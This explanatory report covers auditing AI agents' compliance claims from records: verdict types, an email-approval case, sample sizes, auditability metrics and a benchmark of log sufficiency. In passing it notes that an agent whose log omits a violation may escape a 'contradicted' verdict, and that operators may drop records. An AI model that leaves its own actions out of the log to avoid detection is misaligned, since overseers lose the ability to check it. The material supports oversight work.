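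The rewritten claims are narrower than the originals. The email claim now covers only messages with attachments, and the refund claim ends on 8 March because version 8 took effect the next day. A customer who reads only "we pay refunds on time" wouldn't know about these limits, so the shop should publish the long version too.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

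- *Contradicted:* the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy.
- *Supported:* the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied.
- *Undecidable:* neither of these is the case, and the auditor names the missing record.

The refund of 2 March contradicts the shop's claim because the bank paid it four days late, so the auditor doesn't need to check the other 8,000 or so refunds from those eight days. To support the claim, she would need to confirm that every refund was on time. If all but one were on time and the bank had lost its record of that one, the verdict would be "undecidable".

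Sometimes the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval. The auditor then also has to know that the approval records are complete for the relevant period. If half the approval records have been lost, the absence of one proves little.

The shop would get the same verdict, "contradicted", for one late refund as for 4,000. Zhao and colleagues leave aside materiality, the auditor's question of whether an error is large enough to matter. A shop that expects a few failures should therefore claim that it pays at least 99% of refunds on time, which an auditor can also test.

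### The email case in five states

Zhao and colleagues work through the email claim with five states of the evidence, which they label A to E.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though the agent's task involves just one outside lawyer. The auditor can criticise this setup but can't decide whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration doesn't show which emails the agent sent.

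State B adds three records of one email. At 10:02:11 the authorisation server logged that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent's log cites that grant. At 10:02:15 the gateway delivered the email to that recipient, and the digest it calculated for the attachment matches the approved one. This email complied, but to confirm the claim the auditor still has to match every other email in March to an approval in the same way.

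In state C, another email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface but no reference to a grant. The gateway's log shows that the email arrived with the same attachment, and the authorisation server has no grant that covers it. This contradicts the claim, provided the server's log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued the grant, which may begin before March.

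State D covers the lost hour of server logs. The agent's entry for an email cites no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The auditor gives this email a verdict of undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

State E is the fourth email, which appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. The server has no grant for this one either, but the verdict is undecidable because the auditor can't tell who sent the message. In state C, the agent's own entry identified the sender.

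The contrast between C and E gives operators an awkward incentive, because a violation the agent logs leads to the verdict "contradicted", while one it omits may lead to "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the record lacks the needed evidence. A buyer can write the contract so that "undecidable" counts as a failure whenever the operator should have kept the missing record.

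Zhao and colleagues invented all the records in this case and ran no agent, and they write that it "measures nothing". They haven't tested the method either, but they suggest doing so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take. Until somebody does this, the case explains the method clearly but provides no evidence that auditors would apply it correctly.

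The researchers report one measurement, for a different kind of claim: the test scores that operators cite. They reran their own benchmark for tools that detect agents with more permissions than their tasks need. One set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging every agent. An auditor should therefore ask for the score on each source and the score of a trivial method.

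### A click in the interface and an approved grant

In state C, somebody apparently clicked "confirm". The agent's own software recorded the click under Alvarez's account, but the entry doesn't show whether Alvarez saw the final recipient and attachment. The click may therefore not be sufficient approval, although the firm might think it is.

A grant comes from a server that another team runs. The grant lists the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a person has to sign in and approve it before the agent sends the email. An agent can also get grants on its own behalf, but these don't count under policy P-7.

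Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor can never reach a verdict of "supported" unless the independent records show that a person approved each action, including the details that determine its effect. The reasoning is the same as for the unrecorded €900 payment, since the agent's log could look identical if nobody had approved anything.

AIMS, the working-group draft that replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues, keeps the rule that a local confirmation isn't enough, but it doesn't require a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The firm's own policy sets that requirement, and without it the email in state C wouldn't have contradicted any of the firm's claims. AIMS also says that approvals during a running task may need further design work.

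A grant shows that Alvarez approved this recipient and this attachment, but not that Alvarez read the document or understood the consequences. Requiring a click for every action may make this worse, because people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. P-7 therefore lets one grant cover several documents for the same recipient. Similarly, for refunds above €200, the shop could have a supervisor approve a list of ten refunds with their amounts and accounts, and the payment gateway would refuse any order not on the list.

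### How far a sample gets

An auditor doesn't need to sample March's refunds to test the €200 limit, because software can check all 31,000 of them. She needs a sample for work that takes a person's time, such as reading a customer's message and the warehouse's notes to see whether the goods came back.

Suppose 5% of the refunds broke the rule. The chance that 59 randomly chosen refunds would all comply is then:

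`0.95^59 = 0.0485`

If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of finding no exceptions would be 5.1% in a sample of 58 refunds, and 59 is the smallest sample that brings it below 5%. An auditor who finds no exceptions among 59 refunds can therefore report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. This means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample of that size would have no exceptions less than one time in twenty. ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a general method for samples in which the inspector finds no defects.

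Larger samples give tighter limits. The second and third rows of this table come from the American accountants' institute, as reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. The first row uses the same kind of calculation.

| Sample size | Upper limit with no exception | Upper limit with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
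| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Auditors don't always use the smallest possible sample. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide from the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), gives a sample size of 64 for the same confidence and failure rate and rounds it up to 65. The figure comes from sampling software, and the guide doesn't give the formula. The guide treats these sizes as minimums and mentions a first audit, a very high volume of activity and earlier findings as possible reasons to sample more.

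In a month with 31,000 refunds, the 5% limit would allow up to 1,550 failures, so a clean sample can't support a claim about every refund. A sample of 59 is also nearly useless for finding a single large fraud, since it would have a 0.2% chance of including that refund.

The calculation works only if the list the auditor samples from is complete. HUD OIG tells auditors to check this first, for example by reconciling the list with other records. If the harness left 500 refunds out of the trail, none of them can appear in the sample, and the 5% limit applies only to the refunds that were recorded. A dishonest shop would presumably leave out its worst cases, so the auditor should compare the trail with the bank statement before drawing the sample.

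The inspector general also wants separate samples where controls differ significantly between locations. By the same logic, the auditor should sample refunds under version 7 and version 8 separately if the change affected the rule she is testing. She should draw the sample herself, after the shop has lodged the month's last checkpoint with a witness, because if the shop knew the case numbers earlier, it could tidy up those 59 files.

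### Five dimensions of an auditable agent

Before testing a claim, an auditor may want to know whether an agent's records are good enough to test any claim at all. Nian and colleagues break this question into five dimensions, each with two metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions with a record; share of the necessary fields in those records |
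| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as approvals and retries, that the records show; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Share of rules that the records can settle; delay between a violation and the time when the records reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions that an auditor can trace back to whoever started them; average length of the chain she can recover |
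| Evidence integrity | Can she trust the records? | Protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it |

Each dimension has two metrics because a log can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a refund agent makes 1,000 payments and the trail contains 990 of them. The first metric, the share of payments recorded, is 99%. The second is the share of required fields that the records contain. If each record should have an amount, a time, a recipient and a policy version but has only the amount and time, the second metric is 50%.

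Several of these metrics are hard to use. The auditor can't calculate the 99% from the trail alone, because it contains only the 990 recorded payments. She also needs the bank's figure of 1,000. Similarly, she may not be able to tell from the records whether an approval phase never took place or the harness failed to record it, which Nian and colleagues treat as an open problem. They would call an agent auditable if its metrics pass certain thresholds, but they offer no guidance on where to set them. For the shop, a 99% threshold would allow 310 unrecorded refunds in March.

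They support the framework with three sets of results. In the first, a scanner searched the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are signs of careless engineering, but they don't measure how complete or trustworthy the projects' logs are. The count may also include many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives.

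The second set comes from Aegis, software that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. In a test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to answer. If the same rate of false alarms held for a thousand refunds a day, they would affect about 12 customers daily. The researchers chose the 48 attacks themselves, so the result doesn't show how Aegis would do against attacks they hadn't thought of.

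For the third set, they tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method makes each agent favour certain words in a pattern too subtle for readers to notice, and an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right one. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The operator has to set up the method before the agents write anything, and it can't reveal whether they followed a policy. It would be of little use for auditing the refund agent, which works alone and whose important actions are payments.

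Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves. They acknowledge that they haven't done a complete audit of a single deployed agent, so the five dimensions are best used as a checklist. Their Auditability Card is such a checklist, with six questions for operators, one for each dimension and one about what happens when logs are missing.

### When records exist but don't answer the question

An orderly log may still lack the evidence needed to answer an auditor's question, and a hurried reviewer can miss this. For *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) generated records of agents' decisions in eight formats, including the audit trails of Ojewale and colleagues and the Aegis log. He produced one complete version in each format and seven damaged ones, for example with the policy records or the chain of authority missing, or with conflicting identities. Of the 64 cases, only the eight complete ones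 had enough evidence to answer all the questions about who acted, on whose authority and under which policy.

| Check | Cases it judged sufficient | Of these, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace of the run? | 56 | 48 |
| Do the records fit a valid data format? | 56 | 48 |
| Is there a signed or hash-chained ledger? | 40 | 32 |
| Are four kinds of document all present? | 8 | 0 |
| Do the records pass their format's own validator? | 8 | 0 |
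| Solozobov's scorer, which examines each property separately | 8 | 0 |

The first two checks therefore gave a false pass in 75% of all cases, and the third in 50%. When Solozobov removed the policy records, all eight files passed all three checks. A neat, hash-chained refund log without a policy version would also pass.

The percentages depend heavily on how Solozobov damaged the records. Within each type of damage, a check was right about all eight formats or wrong about all eight. The 75% figure therefore means that the check was wrong in six of his eight conditions, and different conditions would have produced a different figure. He cautions that his synthetic cases don't show how often such gaps occur in real systems.

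His own scorer is also weaker than it looks in the table. It never approved an insufficient file, but it answers "insufficient" by default, and two much simpler checks did equally well. Its advantage over them should be that it tells the auditor which property lacks evidence, but it was right in only 56.25% of those judgements, and a coin toss would average 50%. On what the agent was allowed to do and what it actually did, it was right in only 16 of 64. An auditor can conclude from this benchmark that the existence of a log proves little, but the scorer isn't yet reliable enough for finding the gaps.

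### What makes a trail usable

An auditor with a well-defined claim can still lose days if she can't find, open or check the records. The shop can prevent most of these delays with six measures, some of which are better supported by evidence than others.

| Measure | What it does for the auditor | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers | She can follow case 4471 from the customer's message to the bank | Experience from a real incident |
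| Search by case and date | She finds the right records without reading thousands | A small simulation |
| Export with proofs | She can check a file without access to the shop's systems | Mathematics, for the proofs |
| A checker she can run herself | She doesn't have to believe the shop's "valid" | Experiments on mechanical checks, without auditors |
| A list of known gaps | She knows which claims the trail can't settle | Logic and professional judgement |
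| A tested time to produce a file | She knows whether the shop can answer before her deadline | Professional judgement |

Practical evidence is strongest for shared identifiers, which let OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their records of the July attack. For refunds, the request key and bank reference connect the records, provided nobody reuses or renumbers them when the shop changes its software.

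The evidence that searchable fields help comes from tests of Agent Flight Recorder. Its designers wrote the test queries, so the fields may help an outsider less. The auditor also needs to search separately by decision date, record date and policy version, since a search for "March" could refer to any of them.

An export for case 4471 should contain its records, the inclusion proofs, the checkpoint with the witness's signature, the text of version 7, and the values and salts of the fields the auditor is allowed to see. The proofs are mathematically sound, but a typical auditor may not understand the package. A one-page summary in plain language would help, as long as each statement in it refers to a numbered record.

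The auditor should get the checker from someone other than the shop, or at least have an expert read its code. She can also test it easily by changing €120 to €150 in a copy of the file, which should make the check fail. This would expose a placeholder like the one in Microsoft's tutorial, which always returned "valid". She has good reason to use a program, because the one Dai and colleagues built caught falsified records that AI readers missed. But it needed an outside ledger, and a checker that reads only the shop's export can't detect an omitted refund.

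The shop's list of known gaps should include every outage, lost log and type of action that nobody records, with dates. Before she starts, the auditor can then exclude those periods from the claim or look for another source. No experiment shows that such lists save time, but the verdict in state D depends on this information. Buyers should also ask, before signing, whether they or their auditor will be able to obtain each record.

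An auditor can easily test how long a file takes to produce by picking a case for a proof drill. What counts as fast enough is a matter of judgement. An organisation that needs three days per file could comfortably handle one complaint, but one person preparing files for a sample of 59, one after another, would take almost six months.
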